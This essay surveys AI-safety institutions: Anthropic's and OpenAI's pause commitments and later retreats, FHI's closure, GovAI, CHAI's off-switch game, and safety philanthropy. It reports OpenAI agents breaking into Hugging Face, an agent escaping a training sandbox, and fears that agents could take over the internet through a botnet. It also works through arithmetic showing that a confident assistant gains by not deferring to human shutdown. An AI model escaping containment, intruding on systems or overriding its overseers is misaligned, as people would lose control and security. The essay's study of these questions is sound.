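Anthropic's promise was better than the Charter's in several ways. It concerned Anthropic's own models, which the company could test, and the test results determined what it had to do. It also required no forecast, because the safeguards had to be ready whenever the capability arrived.

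The policy had some of its intended effects. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for helping people make biological and similar weapons, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic, more than 16 companies had also committed to some kind of safety plan by early 2025, as Amodei's theory predicted.

But Anthropic could also change the requirements. About a week before it released Opus 4, it revised the security standard the model would have to meet to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. There may have been good technical reasons, since trusted employees are very hard to defend against. Even so, narrowing the standard just before it was needed made a pause less likely.

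### Dropping the promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The new version separated the measures Anthropic would take regardless of what others did from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on the risks from its models.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic had also found its thresholds harder to apply than it expected, because tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. A company acting alone probably couldn't provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against theft by a determined government. Anthropic had hoped governments would turn policies like its own into rules for everyone, but they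 hadn't.

These were real problems, but they don't all have the same solution. Ambiguous tests are a reason to write better tests or to treat unclear results as positive, as Anthropic had done with Opus 4. Only the argument about competitors is a reason to drop the pause.

### Limits for everyone

After giving up on pausing alone, Anthropic in June 2026 became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The same month, Amodei asked for binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves aircraft designs before airlines can use them. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

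Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. He thought a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

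His plan had three steps.

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with governments' help.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman said OpenAI would match it, as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026).

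The second step soon faced an antitrust challenge. Amodei had written that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, and Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down, citing both statements as evidence. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Whatever its merits, the lawsuit gives companies a reason to say less about what they would do if others did the same.

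OpenAI's leaders had also become more worried. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In November he proposed that companies adopt the same limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Altman and Brockman backed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

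This is much the same promise as Anthropic's scaling policy, with a threshold, a required safeguard and a pause. It differs mainly in that every company would use the same thresholds. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had already proposed a joint version, suggesting that when one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers should pause related work too.

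### Measuring the limit

Pachocki suggested setting the limits in terms of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words), let *p*ᵢ be the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*. The average loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ),

and perplexity is e^*L*. If a model gives the right token a probability of one in ten every time, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum.

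A company can easily calculate a model's perplexity and compare it across several generations of models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published how their models' perplexity changed over time. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. A perplexity limit would therefore miss much of what makes models capable and push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan also thought the limit would be easy to game.

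In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much this matters, using models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of capability still rose 52% as fast as they did among the best of these models, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov wasn't sure the result would hold for the leading companies, but if it did, a strict limit could slow progress by about half at most. The effect might be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve the first stage would put more effort into the second.

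The proposal has more basic gaps. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

### Why the promises weakened

OpenAI's promise to assist a rival was weak mainly because its conditions were vague. Nobody can check whether a project is "value-aligned" the way they can check whether a company publishes its research. Anthropic defined its capability thresholds more precisely, but later found that its tests couldn't always show whether a model had crossed one. Clear thresholds depended on measuring these capabilities, which nobody knew how to do well in 2023.

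Vague conditions are more harmful when the company that made the promise also decides whether it applies. OpenAI would judge whether a rival was close to AGI, and Anthropic judged its own tests and could rewrite its own rules. In his second essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic would again be the one to decide whether the condition was met, and it would have to give up its business to act on it. Karpf made a similar objection to industry self-regulation in general, especially while Anthropic was preparing to go public.

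Embedded evaluators can report that a company has broken a commitment, which an employee might be afraid to do, but they can't make the company keep it. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence behind METR's first big report.

A pause also means giving up more progress as AI development speeds up. On METR's index, Anthropic gained about 1.7 points every six weeks before October 2025 and about 3.3 points afterwards. A company that promised in 2023 to pause would therefore have given up nearly twice as much progress by pausing in late 2026, when the reasons to pause were also much stronger.

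### The case for changing them

The companies argue that keeping a rigid promise to pause would have let a less careful developer take the lead. Suppose the leading developer is three months ahead of the next one and stops for six months. The most advanced AI then arrives only three months later, because the second company catches up and carries on. When the first company starts again, it is three months behind and has less influence over how other developers behave. If a company that was already behind paused, it would not delay the most advanced AI at all.

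This is a good argument against an unlimited promise to pause, but a weaker one against a limited promise, because the leader in this example can stop for up to three months without losing first place. Anthropic's revised policy allowed for something close to a limited pause. According to *TIME*, the company would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. That is more realistic than the old promise, but it also requires Anthropic to judge whether it is leading.

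The argument also holds only if the company making it is more careful than its rivals. OpenAI's founders believed this about their company, and Anthropic's founders later believed it about theirs. If every developer believes it is the most careful, each has a reason to continue, so none of them pauses.

Both companies delayed some work on their own in 2026, after saying how hard this would be. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain it). In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, as Landymore reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect it against theft. Anthropic will also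 wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

These delays make it harder to believe that no company can stop alone, even for a few weeks. They also show how odd the timing of Anthropic's decision was. Anthropic had promised to pause at a time when extra time was of little use to it, and it dropped the promise seven months before Amodei explained, in September, why extra time had become so useful. He thought that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that by 2026 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

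## University institutes at Oxford and Berkeley

FHI and CHAI had no products to launch, so they never faced the commercial pressure that weakened OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises. But both depended on people they didn't control. FHI needed Oxford's administrators to let it hire and spend money, and CHAI needed AI developers to adopt a new way of designing machines.

### FHI's slow plan

In 2006 Bostrom described FHI's research agenda as "opportunistic". FHI's researchers looked for important questions that few people were studying, showed that progress was possible, and moved on once others took them up. According to Sandberg, AI became one of FHI's main subjects partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, the 2014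 bestseller *Superintelligence*.

FHI expected its ideas to reach developers and policymakers eventually, and some did. Sam Altman praised *Superintelligence* in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, and Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee that October. In 2016 FHI opened a strategic AI research centre to study how geopolitics and institutions would affect the development of advanced AI.

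This approach takes years to have an effect, and Bostrom saw that there might not be enough time. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) reported in its update for the first quarter of 2017 that he had begun a project on what the AI safety community could do "in worlds with short timelines to AGI". Few people were asking that question then, but he doesn't seem to have published an answer. Sandberg's account of FHI's work on AI risk and governance doesn't mention the project. Bostrom may have shared his conclusions privately, as his colleague Eric Drexler was doing with some AI safety papers at the time.

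FHI's next programmes suited a long wait for AGI. In 2018 it began funding doctorates and offering young researchers two years to explore the subjects it studied. By 2024, Ough reports, Bostrom had come to prefer shorter projects to books, because books take years to write and AGI might come soon.

### The freeze at Oxford

Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million in 2018, about ten times what FHI had expected to spend in 2017. This was the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received, but much of it stayed unspent because the faculty could process few new hires. In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising funds. It allowed occasional exceptions, but by June 2022 FHI's staff had shrunk to its 2017 size.

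FHI's staff blamed bureaucracy. They once counted 308 emails about getting one small grant into FHI's account after the donor and the university had approved it. Another time, a donor offered to pay for worldwide forecasts of Covid-19, but FHI couldn't go ahead because accepting the grant and hiring outside programmers was too difficult.

The university also complained that FHI staff used Gmail instead of the official email system, travelled without risk assessments, and forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card, which left the faculty paying the monthly charges. These were small offences, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI, thought the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021. He told Bostrom in a letter that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with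 the university. Sandberg also concedes that FHI invested too little in university politics.

In January 2023 Bostrom published a 1996 email in which he had made an offensive claim about race and intelligence, and apologized for it. The university suspended him while it investigated, and FHI's staff couldn't get answers about their future because the university would discuss it only with Bostrom, as director. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

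Senior staff looked for ways to save FHI, including appointing a separate chief executive, moving to the physics department, and leaving Oxford. None of these plans worked out, partly because staff valued the connection with Oxford. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it wouldn't renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Sandberg attributes the closure to "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Bostrom called it "death by bureaucracy" in a statement quoted by the Oxford Times, and complained of pressure to conform. Oxford has said publicly only that it regularly reviews how to organize its research and decided to close FHI after such a review. Bostrom told Ough that the university had privately cited a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. He also said it had denied that the email played any part, and Oxford hasn't contradicted him.

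The pace of AI had little to do with FHI's closure. The freeze began two years before ChatGPT, and neither side has cited developments in AI as a reason. The faculty's rules don't fully explain the closure either. The Global Priorities Institute, another young institute with broad interests, was still open under the same faculty when Ough wrote in November 2024, though it produced more conventional academic work. FHI probably closed because it was an unusual institute in a rigid faculty and its director put little effort into managing the relationship.

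AI contributed indirectly, because growing interest in AI risk had brought FHI the money and staff that made it larger than the faculty responsible for it, and most of its researchers were no longer philosophers. The timing also made the hiring freeze more damaging. Between the releases of GPT-3 and GPT-4, governments became much more interested in questions that FHI had studied for over a decade, but the institute couldn't hire people to help answer them.

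### How GovAI left

Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, set up FHI's AI governance programme in 2017, and it became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) the following year. GovAI was FHI's largest team when it left the university in 2021 and became an independent non-profit.

Sandberg says GovAI left Oxford to escape the faculty's restrictions. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* gives a more specific reason. DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior job, and GovAI could remain an Oxford research centre only if he also kept his university post, which Oxford wouldn't allow. GovAI had already been considering becoming a non-profit to reduce its administrative work, so both explanations are probably true.

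The university's rule prevented a conflict of interest. GovAI first planned for Dafoe to remain a co-leader while working at DeepMind. A reader of the announcement asked how GovAI could then do impartial research on regulating AI companies. GovAI promised that people would withdraw from decisions in which they had a clear conflict, and it later published a conflict-of-interest policy. By the time GovAI relaunched, Dafoe had become its president, an advisory role, and Ben Garfinkel was leading the organization.

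GovAI initially stayed in the same building as FHI, according to its relaunch announcement. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity based there, temporarily handled GovAI's finances. GovAI said it would use the added flexibility of its new structure to train more people.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) states that the organization ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, about as many as all of FHI had at its peak, and that its spending nearly doubled that year to $11.9 million. It opened a London office and ran its first fellowship in Washington. About 18,000 people applied for its three-month fellowships, and it accepted 81. About 60% of former fellows had a longer-term job in AI governance a year later.

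GovAI also worked more directly with decision-makers. Its researchers advised AI companies on their safety policies, and one of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Separately, GovAI asked specialists to forecast when language models would have certain abilities relevant to biological weapons. The models already had some abilities that the specialists hadn't expected until after 2030.

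Comparing FHI and GovAI is probably the best available test of how much Oxford slowed this kind of work. They shared staff, subjects and a major donor, but only GovAI could hire freely. The comparison is imperfect because demand for AI policy research also grew enormously after ChatGPT. But FHI had more money than it could use, so its lack of growth wasn't due to funding.

Oxford gave FHI the chance to start. Sandberg thinks long-term money with few conditions is worth more than a large sum, and FHI's first grant supported research on subjects that most academics thought eccentric. The institute had more security than its researchers, who usually had contracts of two or three years. FHI wanted people from every discipline, but hiring a senior researcher whose field belonged to another faculty was almost impossible.

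### Berkeley's assistance game

CHAI's main idea was that a machine should be unsure what people want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists the three principles of Stuart Russell's version: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from what people do.

An assistance game is a mathematical version of these principles. A person and a machine act in the same world and get the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The machine therefore has to learn the goal while it helps, by watching the person or asking questions.

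*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used the idea to study whether a machine would let someone switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Researchers at MIRI and FHI had earlier tried to solve this by adjusting the machine's goal, but at best this made the machine indifferent to being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a machine that would prefer to leave the decision to a person.

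Suppose an AI assistant has classified some files as duplicates. Deleting them gains the user 10 points if the classification is right and loses the user 10 if it is wrong. The assistant can delete the files immediately, switch itself off for 0 points, or propose the deletion and wait. If it waits, the user can approve the deletion or switch the assistant off, which also gives 0 points.

If the assistant is 60% sure that it is right, deleting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average. If it waits, a user who never makes mistakes will approve the deletion when it is right and stop it when it is wrong, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average. The assistant therefore gains an average of 4 points by not disabling its off switch.

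Real users make mistakes. The table shows the average value of each choice for a less confident assistant and a more confident one.

| Choice | 60% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Delete immediately | 2 | 9 |
| Wait for a user who is never wrong | 6 | 9.5 |
| Wait for a user who is wrong 10% of the time | 5 | 8.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The assistant that is 95% sure does better by ignoring a user who is wrong 10% of the time. Let *p* be the assistant's confidence, at least 50%, and *e* the user's error rate. Deleting immediately is worth 20*p* − 10, and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Waiting is better when *e* < 1 − *p*, so the assistant defers only if the user is less likely than the assistant to be wrong. An assistant that is completely certain never defers to a user who sometimes makes mistakes.

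People sometimes want a machine not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a machine that is confident and wrong also has little reason to defer. As a machine learns, it becomes more capable and more confident, so it has less reason to defer. Uncertainty makes a machine safer only if the machine's confidence is justified, and the off-switch game doesn't show how to ensure that.

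Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic kind of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the machine might have, but it was still about an idealized machine choosing among three actions.

### After language models

Developers turned language models into useful assistants without assistance games, by training them on people's judgments of their answers, which was much easier. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote, explains why assistance games had received so little attention. Planning under uncertainty about someone's goal takes an enormous amount of computation. The machine also needs an accurate model of how people behave, or it will infer the wrong goals from their actions. Earlier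 experiments had mostly used tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals.

Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game, based on Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. A player builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Each correct block earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point. With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong. The researchers then trained a network to predict the finished house and the player's next moves, and the assistant used those predictions to plan ahead.

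The new assistant built about 27% of the house and reduced a simulated player's work from 200 actions to 158. It also learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks. Human players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

These are good results for a method that many researchers had thought impractical. But Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare it with full training on human feedback, which was hard to adapt to the game, so they haven't shown that it beats the method companies use. The game also involved building a house with a definite plan, and people often don't know exactly what they want.

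More than two years after ChatGPT's release, they also left language models for future work. They suggested treating each message in a conversation as a move in the game, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions and less reason to deceive the user. However, it would learn to satisfy the judge, which could also be wrong.

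The choice of Minecraft shows one limit of university research. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a game that academic laboratories could afford to train systems on, so they used a world of 1,100 blocks. OpenAI's safety team, by contrast, could test its ideas on GPT-3 and on its customers' requests. CHAI had time to develop an alternative to the companies' methods but no comparable way to test it on the most important systems.

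### Russell's turn to regulation

Russell didn't give up on assistance games, but he increasingly asked governments to act, and he signed several open letters about AI. Fortune (2023) reported in September on his proposal for "red lines", limits that governments around the world would set on AI.

According to an article for the World Economic Forum (2025), such limits might bar AI systems from copying themselves without permission, breaking into computers, or helping anyone develop weapons of mass destruction. Unlike the assistance game, these rules don't require developers to build AI in a particular way, so a government could apply them to language models or to whatever replaces those models.

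Russell also helped build the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, an organization that could argue for common standards. It was founded in 2024, and he is its president. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026) reports that it has 136 affiliated organizations from more than 100 countries. In February 2026 he spoke for it at a meeting in New Delhi on international safety coordination, summarized in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). The same month, Market Realist (2026) reported his warning that companies in an AI arms race were playing Russian roulette with humanity, and his call for governments to step in.

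A professor can make that argument more credibly than an AI company can, because he doesn't gain if regulation holds back a competitor. But his independence doesn't make the rules easier to enforce. Some violations are easy to recognize afterwards. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, people could see that they had crossed one of these lines without having to work out the agents' goals. Supporters of red lines also want developers to show in advance, with high confidence, that a system will stay within the limits, and nobody has yet worked out how to do this for a capable language model.

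## How Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours redirected money and careers

Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million and CHAI its launch grant, and it could change what the field worked on by changing what it funded. 80,000 Hours could also influence the field's work through the careers it recommended. Both made AI risk a priority in 2016 and spent the next decade deciding how much of their other work to give up for it.

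### The 2016 plan

Open Philanthropy chose causes by asking how much was at stake, how little others were doing, and whether its money would help. Holden Karnofsky thought the stakes were high enough for AI risk to deserve attention even with only a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He also knew of no other private funder of similar size, because Elon Musk had shifted from funding FLI's grants to funding OpenAI.

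Karnofsky had long doubted that money would help with AI safety, because he thought AI's methods would change so much that early technical work would be useless by the time it mattered. A 10% chance of advanced AI within 20 years weakened that argument. His advisers also convinced him that some problems were worth studying no matter when it arrived, such as how to stop a system from tampering with its own reward.

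There were few "shovel-ready" grants to make, so Karnofsky committed senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. The main aim was to build the field, so that the new researchers would be available later even if their first projects came to nothing. This was a good hedge against being wrong about the technique, but it offered little protection if AI arrived early, because fields grow slowly.

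Karnofsky worried that he and his colleagues were in an echo chamber. They asked 35 AI researchers they didn't know well to talk with them, and 25 had agreed by the time he wrote. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but this was less reassuring than it looked because a few prominent researchers they suspected of scepticism had declined to talk. Karnofsky also promised a formal review in about a year, but he didn't say what finding would make Open Philanthropy cut back.

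### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership instead. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, oversee its safety and governance work with one other member, and visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) states that the case for the grant depended on this partnership more than on anything the money would buy.

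Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was meant to prepare for transformative AI arriving within 20 years, a possibility that field-building was poorly suited to. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important in that case, with far more influence than any group that worked only on safety. It also thought that planning more than ten years ahead was very hard, and that a close relationship with a leading laboratory would help it react to whatever happened.

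Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the OpenAI grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. It was eight times the size of the $3.75 million grant, also over three years, described in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. Hoffman argued that a laboratory with $1 billion in pledges didn't need the money, and that its real gain was an endorsement from a funder concerned about safety.

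Open Philanthropy disclosed that it also had personal ties to OpenAI. It had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging OpenAI to be a leading laboratory. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The advisers were right about OpenAI's importance despite these conflicts of interest.

Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, but that is still hard to tell. Karnofsky had access, since OpenAI listed him in early 2018 as one of four board members. OpenAI published its Charter that spring and created its capped-profit company a year later, but outsiders can't tell how he affected either decision. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had talked to Karnofsky about the grant wrote that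 Karnofsky had pressed OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but conceded that a board member's influence is difficult to establish. Karnofsky had left the board well before a safety-minded vote mattered most, when the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023.

Critics have also asked whether the grant helped to start the AI race. The same commenter thought OpenAI would certainly have existed without it and would probably have raised its next round of money sooner. Another participant replied that AI research is a gamble, so the $30 million gave OpenAI more attempts at a result impressive enough to attract Microsoft. Both could be right, but the effect was probably small, because the grant provided $10 million a year and Musk thought by 2018 that OpenAI needed billions a year.

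### From training programmes to billion-dollar years

Open Philanthropy's early AI funding went mostly to training programmes and young research centres. The table lists some of its grants up to 2020, then yearly totals for technical safety, security and field-building.

| Year | Commitments |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $5.6 million to CHAI over five years |
| 2017 | $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI, each over three years |
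| 2018 | £13.3 million to FHI, which also studied other risks |
| 2019 | $250,000 to the programme that became MATS |
| 2020 | $7.7 million to MIRI over two years |
| 2024 | $168 million in total |
| 2025 | $351 million in total |
| 2026 | More than $1 billion expected |

The totals come from *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) by Coefficient Giving, the name Open Philanthropy adopted in November 2025. Spending had grown by 2024, but the largest increases came well after the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

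The small 2019 grant is the strongest example in favor of field-building. MATS, which pairs aspiring safety researchers with mentors, began as a side project by students connected with Stanford, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now takes around 100 at a time and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, chose this example for a letter about the rewards of early grants, so it isn't a typical case. His wife also now works at MATS. Still, nobody starting in 2025 could have produced those experienced researchers.

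After ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy shifted funding towards work on language models. In 2024 its technical team spent about $25 million on better tests of what language-model agents can do (Berger 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*). The American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of these tests to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or creating pandemics.

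Technical safety research still received only $46 million in 2024, after what Berger called a slow start. In early 2025 his staff concluded that more capable models had made safety experiments easier, and that the field now lacked money and people more than useful ideas. They invited proposals, simplified approval, and gave $157 million that year through more than 200 grants. If the yearly totals count technical research the same way, its share rose from about 27% to 45%.

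In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger explained why he hadn't acted sooner. He wrote that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had. He had begun each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow down, but it hadn't. This surprised him even though his organization had funded some of the best-known work on AI timelines, including Cotra's model.

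Open Philanthropy's new name, Coefficient Giving, had more to do with donors than with AI. Most of its money had come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who plan to give away the vast majority of their wealth in their lifetimes. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that it wanted to advise many donors, and it turned its programmes into funds that others could join. Donors besides Good Ventures provided more than $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025.

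### Faster grants in 2026

In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because helping to start new organizations would take so much staff time. But in August alone Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025 and about 50 times what the whole field had spent in 2016.

Coefficient Giving gave its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI is to get $68 million over three. Twelve days after first talking to the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million for him to start an institute that would draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

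In 2016 Karnofsky wanted his staff to seek a lot of advice and reflect at length before making any major grant. Now a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Some of these quick decisions will turn out badly, and a mistake costs more when the grant is $160 million. But a funder that expects transformative AI within a few years can't take a year to investigate a grant.

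Staff time was the main constraint on grantmaking in 2016, and it still is. Ten years of field-building created many more organizations to fund, but Coefficient Giving says it could do more if it had more grantmakers. It competes for some candidates with AI companies that pay safety staff millions of dollars a year.

### Spending now or later

A foundation can spend its money now or invest it and spend more later. Waiting also gives it time to learn what works. But if transformative AI arrives before the foundation spends the money, it may be too late for the money to do much good.

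The value of saving money for later safety work depends on the forecast for transformative AI. Suppose investments earn 5% a year, transformative AI has a chance *h* of arriving each year, and money is useless for safety once it arrives. A dollar held for *n* years is worth, on average, (1.05 × (1 − *h*))^*n* of today's dollars.

| Forecast | Yearly chance | Value of $1 held for five years |
|---|---|---|
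| 10% within 20 years (Karnofsky, 2016) | 0.5% | $1.24 |
| 35% within 14 years (Cotra, 2022) | 3.0% | $1.09 |
| 50% within four years | 15.9% | $0.54 |

Waiting is better than spending now as long as *h* is below about 4.8%. On this calculation alone, Open Philanthropy would have done better to invest its money in 2016, and even Cotra's much shorter timeline in 2022 wouldn't have changed that. Someone who now gives AI an even chance of arriving by the end of 2030 should spend quickly.

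The calculation leaves out the main benefit of spending early, which is that people and organizations grow too. A 2016 grant that trained researchers who then trained others could easily have beaten a 5% return. Coefficient Giving now makes a related argument. It expects a wave of new donors, partly because of the AI boom, and thinks resources are worth more to organizations today than in two years because they need time to hire and plan before they can use the new money well.

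GiveWell objected in 2015 that later donors would understand the problem better. That was a serious objection when the AI systems didn't exist yet. By 2026 researchers could experiment on models that already did much of the leading laboratories' work, so a funder had less to gain by waiting.

One team at Coefficient Giving, led by Claire Zabel, plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while the other teams plan for a range of possible dates. The head of its AI grantmaking thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer to arrive.

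### 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it also advised people on pandemics, nuclear weapons, factory farming and global health. Its career guide taught readers to compare problems for themselves. 80,000 Hours had long suggested a doctorate in machine learning, which takes around five years, as one route into technical safety research.

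80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would now concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It thought AGI was plausible by 2030, which was much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also saw a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms were fixed, and thought too few people were working on the risks. It called the decision a bet that might not pay off.

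80,000 Hours' *What 80k programmes will be delivering in the near-term* lists what it expected to change.

- Website: staff would stop writing new articles unrelated to AI safety. Older ones would stay online but get less promotion. New visitors would still start with the general career guide.
- Podcast: about 80% of episodes would be about AI, up from roughly 40% over the previous two years.
- Advising: applicants who weren't mainly interested in AI would face a higher bar.
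- Job board: it would still list jobs in global health, climate change and animal welfare, but probably fewer of them, and software would do more of the selection.
- Headhunting: no change, because this service already concentrated on AI.
- Video: the new programme would mostly cover AGI.

80,000 Hours therefore changed its website and podcast far more than its one-on-one services. This mattered because many people had first found the organization through its general material.

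### The objections

Most of the early critics belonged to effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good, and many worried about how the change would affect newcomers. One had discovered the movement while looking for a useful career and thought he would have skipped a website about AI, but he later gave the largest share of his donations to AI causes. An organizer at the University of Chicago expected to stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours for advice. If such cases are common, a narrower organization could recruit fewer people even for AI safety.

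Staff accepted that this was a real drawback. They hoped to reach other people instead, such as older professionals who respond to urgency, and they didn't want to play down a danger they believed in. They also pointed readers to Probably Good, which gives career advice on a wider range of problems.

Several critics wanted 80,000 Hours to keep its name for general advice and start a separate organization for AI. Staff were still considering a second website, but thought a new organization would take too long to build. Build time is a stronger objection if AGI is five years away than if it is fifteen, so this reply depends on the same forecast as the decision to focus on AI.

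That forecast drew criticism too. 80,000 Hours had cited a prediction from the forecasting site Metaculus, but a commenter pointed out that a system could meet that question's definition of AGI by passing some tests, assembling a model car and imitating a person, even if it couldn't do a job that lasts for weeks. The chief executive, Niel Bowerman, agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said he had included it to show how far forecasts had moved. Another critic asked what would happen to the organization's reputation if AI stalled. A staff member replied that it would probably suffer, which would be bad for 80,000 Hours but good for the world.

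Geoffrey Miller, objecting from the other side, saw no credible way to make AGI go well and thought 80,000 Hours should campaign to stop it. He also thought its earlier encouragement to join AI companies had made those companies look safer without making them safer. Staff replied that they were less pessimistic about AGI and doubted that the whole world would stop building it, though work on how to arrange a pause would fit the new strategy.

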